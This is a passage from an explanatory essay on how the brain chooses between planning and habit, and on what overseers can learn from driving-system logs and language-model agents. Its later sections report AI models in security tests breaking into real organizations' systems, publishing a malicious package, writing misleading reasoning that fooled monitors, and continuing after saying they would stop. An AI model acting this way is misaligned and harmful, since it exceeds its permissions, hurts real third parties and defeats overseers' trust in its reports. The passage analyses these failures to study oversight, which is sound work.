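The preferred action changes at w = 0.5. An observer who knew both systems' values exactly, but not w, could not tell which action the person preferred. Even knowing w would help little in predicting a typical person's choice, because the mixed values are so close that the choice is largely random. In this example, pure planners and people acting purely from habit are equally predictable, and people who mix the two are the hardest to predict.

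Brain scans did not clearly separate the two systems either. Daw and colleagues expected a signal in the ventral striatum, an area associated with learning from reward, to reflect only cached values. It reflected both cached and planned values, in proportions that matched people's choices. Daw and colleagues suggested that planning might help train the cached values, which could then reproduce the planner's choices without further search. Dreamer's actor learns from a world model in a similar way.

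### Control by the system with fewer recent errors

The mixture formula treats w as constant during the experiment, so it can't explain how control changes from moment to moment. The 2005 theory also requires calculating a full range of values for every action, which might take so much work that habits would save little. Sang Wan Lee, Shinsuke Shimojo and John O'Doherty proposed a simpler method in *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (2014). In their model, the brain tracks the planner's recent errors in predicting the next state and the habit system's recent errors in predicting reward. Control moves towards the system that has been more reliable.

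Kim, Park and colleagues (2019), in *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration*, give the equation:

dP/dt = α(1 − P) − βP

P is the probability of planning and plays the same role as w. Control shifts from habit to planning at rate α, which falls as the cached values become more reliable. It shifts back at rate β, which falls as the planner becomes more reliable. In a stable environment, P settles at α/(α + β).

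Suppose α is 0.3 and β is 0.1 per trial, so P is 0.75. The transitions then become harder to predict, and β rises to 0.3. On the next trial P falls by 0.3 × 0.75 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.15, to 0.60. After another trial it is 0.54, and it continues falling toward 0.50. An observer would need to know the recent history of errors as well as the current situation to work out how likely the person is to plan.

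According to Caltech's *Pinpointing the Brain's Arbitrator*, two areas near the front of the brain, the inferior lateral prefrontal cortex and the frontopolar cortex, seem to weigh the reliability of the two systems. Kim and colleagues scanned 22 people and found similar signals in the first area, where activity most closely followed the reliability of whichever system was more reliable at the time. This is a correlation, so it doesn't prove that the area controls the balance. In *Disruption of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Decreases Model-Based in Favor of Model-free Control*, Smittenaar, FitzGerald and colleagues (2013) provide causal evidence that a nearby area, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, affects the balance. Disrupting it on the right side of the brain shifted people towards model-free choices, while disrupting it on the left reduced planning only in people with low working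 memory capacity.

Kim and colleagues also tested how task difficulty affects arbitration. People made two choices in a row to earn coloured tokens, whose worth changed on every trial. In some blocks each choice led to its usual result 90 per cent of the time, and in others only half the time. The second choice had either two or four options. People planned more when there were four options, although the researchers had expected them to plan less. But when the results of choices were also unpredictable, people relied on cached values.

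*Contribution of amygdala to dynamic model arbitration under uncertainty* (Woo, Costa and colleagues, 2025) supports the general idea that the brain arbitrates between strategies by their reliability, but the two strategies it examines are not planning and habit. The study concerns the amygdala, a brain area involved in learning about rewards. Monkeys chose between two pictures, one on each side of a screen. In some blocks one picture was rewarded more often wherever it appeared, and in others one side was rewarded more often whichever picture was there. The monkeys had to work out which rule applied. Learning about pictures and learning about sides both rely on past rewards and involve no search through future states.

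Monkeys with damage to the amygdala did worse under both rules, even though researchers have little evidence that the amygdala contributes much to learning about sides. Monkeys with damage to the ventral striatum did clearly worse only when the picture mattered. Woo and colleagues concluded that the amygdala helps to set and update the balance between the two kinds of learning. The groups were small, with six undamaged monkeys, four with amygdala damage and three with striatal damage. The results also don't show that the amygdala sets the balance between planning and habit.

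### When planning is worth the time

Neither of these theories charges the planner for the time it takes. Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, proposed that an animal plans about an action only if the expected gain is greater than the reward it could earn in the meantime:

VPI > R × τ

VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much better the animal could expect to do if it knew the action's true value. R is the average reward per second, and τ is the time that planning takes.

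Suppose an animal is choosing between action A, which has a cached value of exactly 0.7, and action B, which is equally likely to be worth 0.2 or 0.8. Learning B's value would improve the choice only if it were 0.8, and then by 0.1, so the value of perfect information (VPI) is 0.05. If planning takes two seconds and the animal earns 0.02 per second, it gives up 0.04 by planning, which is worthwhile. At 0.03 per second, it would give up 0.06 and should act from habit. With more training, the animal may learn that B is worth between 0.45 and 0.55. B can then never beat A, so the VPI is zero and the animal stops planning about B, however little time planning takes.

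This fits an old observation that rats often pause at a junction in a maze and look back and forth between the paths before choosing, and that they do this less as they learn the maze. The theory also explains why animals remain sensitive to devaluation when two options are about equally good. The ranges of the cached values keep overlapping, so planning remains worthwhile.

Keramati and colleagues assume that planning always reveals an action's true value, which they acknowledge is the most questionable part of the theory. They also note that the VPI calculation uses only cached values. Telling a person that the situation has changed therefore updates the plan but not the VPI, so the person may fail to plan when planning would help. The certainty rule fails in the same way after devaluation.

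Kool, Gershman and Cushman (2018), in *Planning Complexity Registers as a Cost in Metacontrol*, tested whether people plan less when planning is harder. Participants chose spaceships that flew to planets, where aliens gave them points. On simple trials, one choice of spaceship determined the planet. On harder trials, participants first had to choose a space station and think ahead to which spaceships would be there. Unlike the original two-step task, this task had no rare transitions, so each choice always led to the same place.

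| Experiment | Average w, simple trials | Average w, first choice in harder trials |
|---|---|---|
| Two seconds per choice | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Ten seconds per choice and more training | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| Planning earned no extra reward | 0.61 | 0.47 |

A few trials in the second experiment tested whether people planned less on the harder trials because they couldn't remember where everything led. These trials offered a large prize on one planet, which people could reach only by planning correctly. The 54 people who made no mistakes on them still planned less on ordinary harder trials. They were able to plan but apparently didn't think it was worth the effort.

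The third experiment is harder to reconcile with the idea that people strictly weigh the effort of planning against its rewards. Kool and colleagues arranged the rewards so that planners would earn no more than people relying on cached values. If planning takes effort, people should have stopped planning altogether, yet the average w on simple trials was 0.61. They may not have been able to learn in a few hundred trials that planning didn't earn them more.

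The finding that harder planning reduces w also seems to conflict with Kim and colleagues' result. One likely reason is that the two studies made planning harder in different ways. Kool and colleagues added a step, which mainly affects the planner. Kim and colleagues added options, which also means that the cached value of each option is based on fewer trials. The tokens in their task also changed value on every trial, so old cached values were unreliable.

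### What shifts the balance

Several conditions make people plan less. Ross Otto and colleagues showed in 2013 that people rely more on cached values in trials with a second demanding task than in trials without one. In another experiment that year, Otto and colleagues found that stress reduced planning but not model-free learning, and that people with high working memory capacity were less affected. Kool and colleagues cite evidence that time pressure reduces planning. An observer who has watched someone only in calm conditions may therefore predict their behaviour badly in an emergency.

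*Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* reports that people planned more for larger rewards, but only in a task where planning was more accurate than relying on cached values. This is compatible with Keramati and colleagues' rule if the larger reward applies to a single choice. In the earlier example, multiplying the rewards for one choice by five raises the VPI from 0.05 to 0.25 and hardly changes the reward forgone while planning. Multiplying every reward by five multiplies both sides of the inequality by five, so it doesn't change the decision about whether to plan.

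Past experience can also change how much people plan in the same situation. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025), in *When models matter*, trained 140 students on a spaceship task with two possible starting screens. For one group, the starting screen was usually the same as on the previous trial, so repeating a successful choice worked well. For the other, it usually changed, so people had to work out which spaceship on the new screen went to the same planet. Both groups then did the same test, in which the screen changed half the time. The second group planned more, by 0.4 standard deviations, although nobody had told either group how often the screen would change.

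People also differ in how much they plan. Claire Gillan and colleagues found in 2016, in large online samples, that people who reported more compulsive behaviour and intrusive thoughts planned less in the two-step task. This link was stronger than those with other psychiatric symptoms. *Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* applies the reliability theory to obsessive-compulsive disorder, using each system's past prediction errors to estimate how uncertain it is. *Computational Perspectives on Cognition in Anorexia Nervosa* (Radzikowska, Pike and Hall-McMaster, 2025) reviews a study in which 41 people with anorexia planned less than 53 healthy people, whether the reward was money or food.

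However, less planning doesn't always mean more habit. Radzikowska and colleagues also describe a study in which people with disordered eating showed less of both planning and model-free learning. In a study of 217 people aged 10 to 32, Petrie and colleagues found that planning, model-free learning and a tendency to repeat the first choice regardless of reward all increased with age. People who scored high on one measure tended to score high on the others. A single weight can't represent this, because a higher w means less influence from cached values. Someone whose choices are more random could have the same w as someone who follows both systems closely.

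### Planning with a misunderstood model

Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare argued in 2020 that apparent habit in the two-step task may be planning with the wrong model. In their simulations, agents that only planned but misunderstood the task could look like they were mixing planning and habit. When they gave people fuller instructions, with a story that explained why the transitions happened, those people planned almost all the time.

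Suppose a planner wrongly believes that rare transitions are flukes and learns only half as much from them. After a common transition, a win makes this planner 20 percentage points more likely to repeat its first choice than a loss does. After a rare transition, a win makes it 10 points less likely to repeat the choice, instead of the 20 points less likely it would be with the right model. The two effects therefore average +5 points instead of canceling out. The usual analysis counts any general tendency to repeat rewarded choices as a sign of cached values, so it would attribute cached values to a planner that has none.

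Some of the evidence from Kool and colleagues supports the same conclusion. In their second experiment, which gave people more training and more time, the median w on simple trials was 1.00, so at least half the participants showed no sign of using cached values on those trials. The median was 0.79 on the harder trials, even though the task had no rare transitions to misunderstand, which suggests that confusion about rare transitions does not explain every departure from planning.

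Pedro Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues reported in 2022 that people who had to learn a version of the two-step task from experience alone behaved at first as if they had only cached values, and only a minority later began to plan. Planning increased sharply once the researchers explained the task's structure. Model-free learning is a simple explanation of the early behaviour, but people without instructions may have been planning with models that nobody tested.

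In 2023, Feher da Silva, Hare and two other researchers extended the challenge to theories based on effort. Clearer instructions led people to plan more correctly with less mental effort, the reverse of what we would expect if planning always took more effort than habit. They also reanalysed the signal in the ventral striatum and found no evidence that it reflected cached values. But these results don't explain why a second task reduces planning. The effort of planning probably depends on how well someone understands the task, so a confused person may find planning much harder than the theories assume.

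The dispute affects how to correct unwanted behaviour. Someone who keeps making a choice out of habit may need to practise a different response, while a better explanation may be enough for someone who is planning with a mistaken model. An observer who sees only the choices could easily apply the wrong remedy, and so could someone overseeing an AI agent whose internal workings are hidden.

### AI agents that decide when to search

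Many AI planners, including MuZero, search part of the way, by a fixed amount, and then use cached values. Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) mention partial search and note that a program could compare uncertainties at each step to decide whether to keep searching or use the cache.

In 2017, Jessica Hamrick and colleagues built an agent that learned how much to search. Before each action, a model-free component called a metacontroller chose how many imagined attempts to make and which of several predictive models to use for each. Every imagined attempt carried a penalty, which the metacontroller learned to weigh against a better result. It learned to use more computation on harder problems and to choose models by both their reliability and the penalty for using them. The agent combined ideas from the second and third theories of arbitration in the brain.

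Kevin Lu, Igor Mordatch and Pieter Abbeel applied something closer to the certainty rule in 2019. Their agent, Adaptive Online Planning, operates in a simulated world that can change without warning and never resets after a mistake. It estimates how uncertain its learned components are and how well its planner is performing, and plans more extensively only when this seems necessary. The agent used less computation than it would have by planning fully at every step, and it still adapted when the world changed. Neither study tested whether an overseer could predict when the agent would search.

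After training, MuZero did almost as well on most tasks without search, so a rule for skipping unnecessary searches would probably skip many. An overseer who relies on reading rollouts would then have none to read for most decisions.

Skipping search can also keep a correction from taking effect. Suppose the delivery robot searches only when its cached values are uncertain. It has driven across the flower bed 1,000 times, so its cached value for that route is very certain. The overseer now adds the 15-point penalty for crushed flowers. A search would send the robot around the bed, but the robot doesn't search because the new penalty hasn't made its cached value any less certain. Designers could avoid this by making the robot search after every change to its objective until they have retrained the cached values.

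Designers can also make an agent record how much it searched before each action, although the record would not show whether the search changed the action. Psychologists have no such record for people and need about 200 choices to estimate one person's average w.

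## Evidence from driving systems and language-model agents in use

Failures of systems in use have real consequences, and somebody has to work out why they happened. But none of these cases is a controlled comparison of the two designs. Two companies' cars may differ in their sensors, training data, maps and cities as well as in how they plan, and companies often publish details only after something has gone wrong. Such records can show what overseers managed to reconstruct with a particular design, but not how much they would have learned with a different one.

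### Separate stages and end-to-end driving

Traditional self-driving software works in stages. Perception turns sensor data into a list of objects with positions and speeds. Prediction forecasts where each object will go over the next few seconds. Planning compares possible paths against those forecasts and picks one. This is a planner with an explicit world model, although the model may be incomplete. For example, if the model forecasts that a van will hold its speed regardless of what the car does, it doesn't predict how the van would react to the car pulling out in front of it.

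An end-to-end network maps sensor data to a path or steering command and is usually trained to imitate human drivers. Tesla moved its driver-assistance software for city streets to this design in 2024, replacing more than 300,000 lines of handwritten code. Such a network may compute forecasts internally, as DRC does in Sokoban, but engineers have no designated place to look up its forecast of a cyclist's movements.

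Many developers now combine the two. In 2023, Yihan Hu and colleagues introduced UniAD, a single network with separate parts for tracking objects, mapping the road, forecasting movement and planning. Training adjusts all the parts together to improve the final plan. In December 2025, Waymo, a robotaxi company, described its system as one large model that still outputs forecasts of other road users and signals for checking the car's planned path. Engineers can read a combined system's forecasts, but its parts also exchange learned features that the forecasts may not reflect.

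### What the logs revealed after failures

The best-known reconstruction concerns an Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in March 2018 as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's logs to work out what its software had registered. The car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but classified her in turn as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier movements, so it could not use them to forecast her path. When it predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, it held off braking for a second, a delay Uber's engineers had added to prevent false alarms. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, got an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. The logs let investigators identify separate faults in classification, prediction and response.

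A Waymo recall shows how a fault can arise between stages. In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for school buses with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, attributes this to a new method of predicting other road users' intentions. The software already had features to keep the car from obstructing buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, it sometimes treated the stopped car as an obstruction and moved it.

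Suppose the planner subtracts 10 points for passing a stopped school bus and 15 for blocking a bus whose driver wants to move. If the prediction stage gives a 20 per cent chance that the driver wants to move, the average penalty for waiting is 3 points, and the car waits. If a new method raises that estimate to 80 per cent, the average penalty for waiting rises to 12 points, and the car passes the bus. The priorities were already wrong, but the fault had no effect until the predictions changed. An overseer who tested each stage separately could easily have missed it. Waymo's fix also changed the priorities, so that the software no longer ranks getting out of the way above staying stopped for a school bus with its lights flashing.

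The company found the cause fairly quickly, but only after cars had shown the behaviour on public roads. The first known case was on 22 September. Engineers identified the fault in October while investigating a rise in the number of cars passing school buses, and the fix began to reach cars on 5 November. Police issued 12 citations linked to the fault, and no collisions occurred.

Waymo's explanation of a second recall is less precise. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. In May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo gave the cause as wrongly prioritizing other hazards "and/or" failing to recognize the construction zone. Wrong priorities are a fault in the objective, while failing to recognize the zone is a fault in the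 car's model of the world. Planners are supposed to make these two kinds of fault easier to separate. Waymo's engineers may know which cars had which fault, but the public explanation doesn't separate them, and the fix changed both recognition and priorities.

A third recall concerned floods. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's cars on faster roads could detect a flooded lane that might be impassable and slow down, but not stop. The cars had detected the flooding in these cases, so the fault lay in their response. Although the fault was known, the permanent remedy was still in development at the time of the report, and Waymo had meanwhile tightened its weather limits and updated its maps.

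In all three recalls, the company wrote the public explanation, which outsiders can't check without the logs. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that NHTSA demanded more details of the company's response after the school-bus incidents. None of these cases involved a purely end-to-end network, so they don't show that such a network would have been harder to diagnose. Developers of such a network could replay the recorded sensor data, remove the flashing lights from the images and see whether the car's path changed. That would test what the network responded to, but would not reveal a mistaken forecast as directly as a log of forecasts does.

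### What a safety case needs from a world model

Developers of safety-critical systems often have to produce a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety* (2026), Zou, a researcher at the University of York, argues that accurate prediction is not enough to make this case for a self-driving car. The safety case also has to set out the assumptions behind the system, the uncertainty of its predictions, the relevant causal relationships, and the only conditions in which the car should drive. Zou notes that most world models do not represent these things explicitly.

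A model can make accurate predictions about its training data and still miss what causes collisions. Suppose the drivers in a training set slow down in fog and so have no more collisions than in clear weather. A model fitted to their trips may correctly predict that foggy trips are no more dangerous, but that prediction will be badly wrong for a car that keeps its normal speed in fog. To approve the car, an engineer needs to know what would happen if visibility fell and nothing else changed.

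Zou's argument also fits the flood recall, in which Waymo's interim remedy was to restrict where and when its cars drove. An operator can impose such limits on an end-to-end network just as well. Checking a world model's forecasts against what happens next would not cover every assumption in the safety case, because traffic forecasts can be accurate even when the road ahead is flooded.

### Agents that plan in words

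Language-model agents are harder to classify than driving systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes such an agent as a language model and a program called a harness, which runs the model in a loop of reasoning, acting and observing the results. Developers train the model mainly to continue text and then to complete tasks, largely without a separate world model. But the model often writes out its reasoning before it acts. It may list steps, predict that a command will fail, or compare two approaches and choose one.

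An agent that writes out a plan before acting resembles a planner, but on the next step it may act immediately, like a reactive policy. The model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on everything before it, so the written reasoning can influence what the model does. But no search procedure forces it to take the option that came out best in the text, and something that never appears in the text may affect the choice.

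In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions by giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 per cent of the time. Written reasoning can still be useful. The same year, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI found that a monitor that read a coding agent's reasoning caught much more cheating than one that saw only its actions.

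### Replaying runs with different evidence

A set of security incidents in 2026 allowed a more direct test of whether stated reasons drive actions. Anthropic had asked several of its Claude models to find a hidden piece of data by breaking into a simulated network. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access, and they broke into real organizations' systems. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four such incidents.

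In the most serious case, the model Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software, and 15 real systems installed it. Throughout the run, the model's reasoning described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic showed each result the model had received to a fresh copy of the model, without the rest of the run. The copies classified 79 per cent of the results as signs of a real system, while the reasoning during the run had clearly labelled only 1 per cent that way.

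The researchers then restarted the runs from critical points with small changes to what the model had read or written. This test is the language-model equivalent of altering a planner's predicted outcome to see whether its action changes.

| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Added signs that the network was real | Still went outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of replays |
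| | Stated outright that a host was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the target was a long-established business | Accessed the target in 67 per cent of replays, compared with 69 without the change |
| | Added a notice forbidding access | Accessed it in 23 per cent |
| Internal research model | Began its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | Backed off in 100 per cent, compared with 5.5 without the change |
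| | Began its reasoning with a statement that the internet was simulated | Backed off in none |

Changing the research model's stated belief changed its action, much as changing a prediction changes what a planner does. Opus 4.7 already described its target as a real company, so more evidence of this did not change its actions, but evidence about permission did. An auditor who read Opus 4.7's reasoning would have understood the facts correctly but would still have needed to find out that permission was the deciding factor.

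Mythos 5's stated reason was the most misleading. In replays from the point where it committed to publishing the package, adding signs that the situation was real raised the share in which it wrote that the target might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but its actions hardly changed. Only an unambiguous statement that the situation was real stopped it from using the original route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22 per cent of replays. Anthropic suspects that the model continued partly because it had already started. A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90 per cent of the time when given immediately before its next step, but only 40 per cent of the time when given three steps earlier.

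Stated intentions were also a poor guide to behaviour. When the researchers asked the research model whether it would take its next step if it knew the target was real, it answered no in 225 of 300 replies. It then carried on with the task in 210 of those 225, usually after arguing that the target was simulated or narrowing what it would do.

Most of these replays covered only a few steps, and in the longer ones another Claude model made up the responses of the outside systems. Anthropic also used language models to classify the results. The comparisons between edited and unedited runs are more reliable than the individual percentages, because a classifier's errors should affect both kinds of run similarly.

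### Whether a visible false belief helped anyone

Nobody used the models' written reasoning to stop the incidents, although Mythos 5's reasoning contained a clear warning more than 1,300 steps before it published the package. At step 82, it wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be an attack and "not okay", but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. PyPI's security system, which had no access to the model's reasoning, removed the package after about an hour.

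Anthropic started looking for such cases only on 23 July, after OpenAI had disclosed an incident. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company identified three incidents the next day, the earliest from April. It found the fourth, from January, in August. The written record evidently made diagnosis quick once somebody looked, but months passed before anyone did.

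Anthropic also initially took the models' reasoning too much at face value. In July, it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had apparently believed everything was simulated. In September, it withdrew this explanation and accepted that it should not have made such strong claims from the models' statements alone.

Automatic monitors can make the same mistake. Anthropic ran an existing monitor, which checks records after the event, on the Mythos 5 run. It flagged about 50 per cent of the model's actions when the reasoning was hidden, but only about 1 per cent when the reasoning was included. The model's repeated statements about a simulation had led the monitor to classify the actions as permitted. In the research model's run, the reasoning helped, because the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model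 had not written about the harm it had caused. An overseer could run a monitor with and without the reasoning and look closely at any run where the results differ.

Other safeguards check each proposed action before the agent takes it. The one in Anthropic's coding product would have blocked 66 per cent of Mythos 5's actions and 55 per cent of Opus 4.7's, but only 7 per cent of the research model's, perhaps because that run looked like an ordinary exercise. Anthropic found that newer monitors, built to detect agents leaving their test environments, reliably caught this behaviour. A safeguard that could stop an action was more useful here than a readable explanation, because nobody was reading the explanation.

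Anthropic's tests before release had not predicted the incidents either, because none combined conflicting signs about whether the environment was real with a task that had no permitted solution. The company has since built a simulated test of this kind. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 per cent of 150 runs, compared with 31 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing that the environment was fake. Because they were correct, it is uncertain whether they would act the same way on a real network.

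This kind of behaviour also occurred without the false statement about internet access. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

### Consulting a world model before acting

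Some developers give a language agent an explicit world model, so that the agent's predictions are separate from its reasoning. Qwen-AgentWorld, which appeared in June 2026, is a language model that predicts how a computer system will respond to an agent's action. An agent can send the model a command, read the predicted result, and decide whether to run the command for real.

*False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer et al., 2026) describes how such a check can fail. A script is supposed to delete leftover files from a project folder, whose location it takes from a stored setting. The world model treats the setting as present, as it usually is on the service where such scripts run, and predicts a harmless clean-up. On the agent's actual machine the setting is missing, so the script deletes system files instead. The predicted result looks entirely normal, like the false predictions that planners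 exploit in robot tasks.

More training would not remove all such errors. Imgrund and colleagues point out that running some programs may be the only way to find out how long they take. Other programs can end in several ways depending on which parts finish first, but the world model predicts only one ending. A model also can't account for software updates released after its training unless somebody supplies that information. In a benchmark designed to expose these weaknesses, the world models failed in up to 95 per cent of cases.

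Even so, a separate prediction gives the overseer something specific to check. In the example of the deleted files, the harness could test whether the setting exists before it runs the script. It could also run the script on a disposable copy of the system, without relying on the learned model. Such a trial run is often possible for software, but not for a car in traffic.

Developers can also make the agent itself commit to a prediction. Li, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *WMLLM*, had a language model design molecules and predict five properties of each one before submitting it for evaluation. The training reward combined the molecule's score with the accuracy of the prediction:

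reward = (1 − α) × score + α × accuracy

An overseer can use the record of predictions to see where the model predicts poorly. But the reward may also favour molecules that are easy to predict. If α is 0.5, a molecule with a score of 0.8 and a prediction accuracy of 0.7 gets a reward of 0.75, while a worse molecule, with a score of 0.6 but an accuracy of 0.95, gets 0.775. Since the same model writes both the prediction and the molecule, an accurate prediction doesn't prove that the model chose the molecule because of that prediction.

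### Policies written as readable code

A language model can also read a world model and write a policy based on it. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex the source code of simulated environments, which specifies exactly how each one responds to actions and assigns rewards. Codex wrote a program to control the agent, tested it, and revised it. The finished program then ran without the language model.

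These programs did better than model-free reinforcement learning on 15 of 16 tasks in which Codex could test its work, and usually needed far less experience. In a puzzle where the agent has to find a key and open a door, Codex reached the target success rate after an average of 1,789 steps in the environment, compared with 400,000 for Dreamer. The programs did less well at precise physical control. On simulated walking and running tasks with only recorded data to learn from, they averaged 60 points, compared with 81 for the best conventional method.

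Many of the rules are easy to read. In a combat game, one type of unit retreats when the nearest enemy of a certain type comes within 2.8 map units, or within 5.7 shortly after the unit has fired. The rule is reactive, but an overseer can use it to predict the unit's next move without a rollout or a probe. The rules are also easy to edit. When a simulated two-legged robot kept falling forward, Codex lowered a speed threshold from 0.29 to 0.22 in two places and made other revisions. The robot then stayed upright for a full run.

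Some programs are less clear. For one running task, Codex fitted a statistical formula to 10,000 recorded steps, so an overseer has no list of rules to read. The argument that programs are readable also relies mainly on examples, and a person might struggle to work out how dozens of thresholds interact.

Codex wrote programs even when it could not see the source code, so the policies' readability did not depend on access to the world model. With the source code, scores were better on eight of the 16 tasks, worse on three and the same on five. The benefit was much larger on a simulated kitchen task with few successful examples to learn from, where the average score rose from 41 to 96 out of 100.

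Readable rules can still fail abruptly in a new situation. In a maze of four rooms, a program written for an agent that sees a 7-by-7 area succeeded every time, but only 1 per cent of the time after the researchers reduced the view to 5 by 5. Codex then revised the program by reading the source code, without any new trials, and success rose to 99 per cent. The same kind of revision did not work in one of the combat scenarios. When the researchers shortened the units' sight, the original program's win rate fell from 85 to 4 per cent, and the revised program won 2 per cent of its battles. When they extended the units' sight, the original program won 98 per cent of its battles, but the revised one won only 71 per cent.
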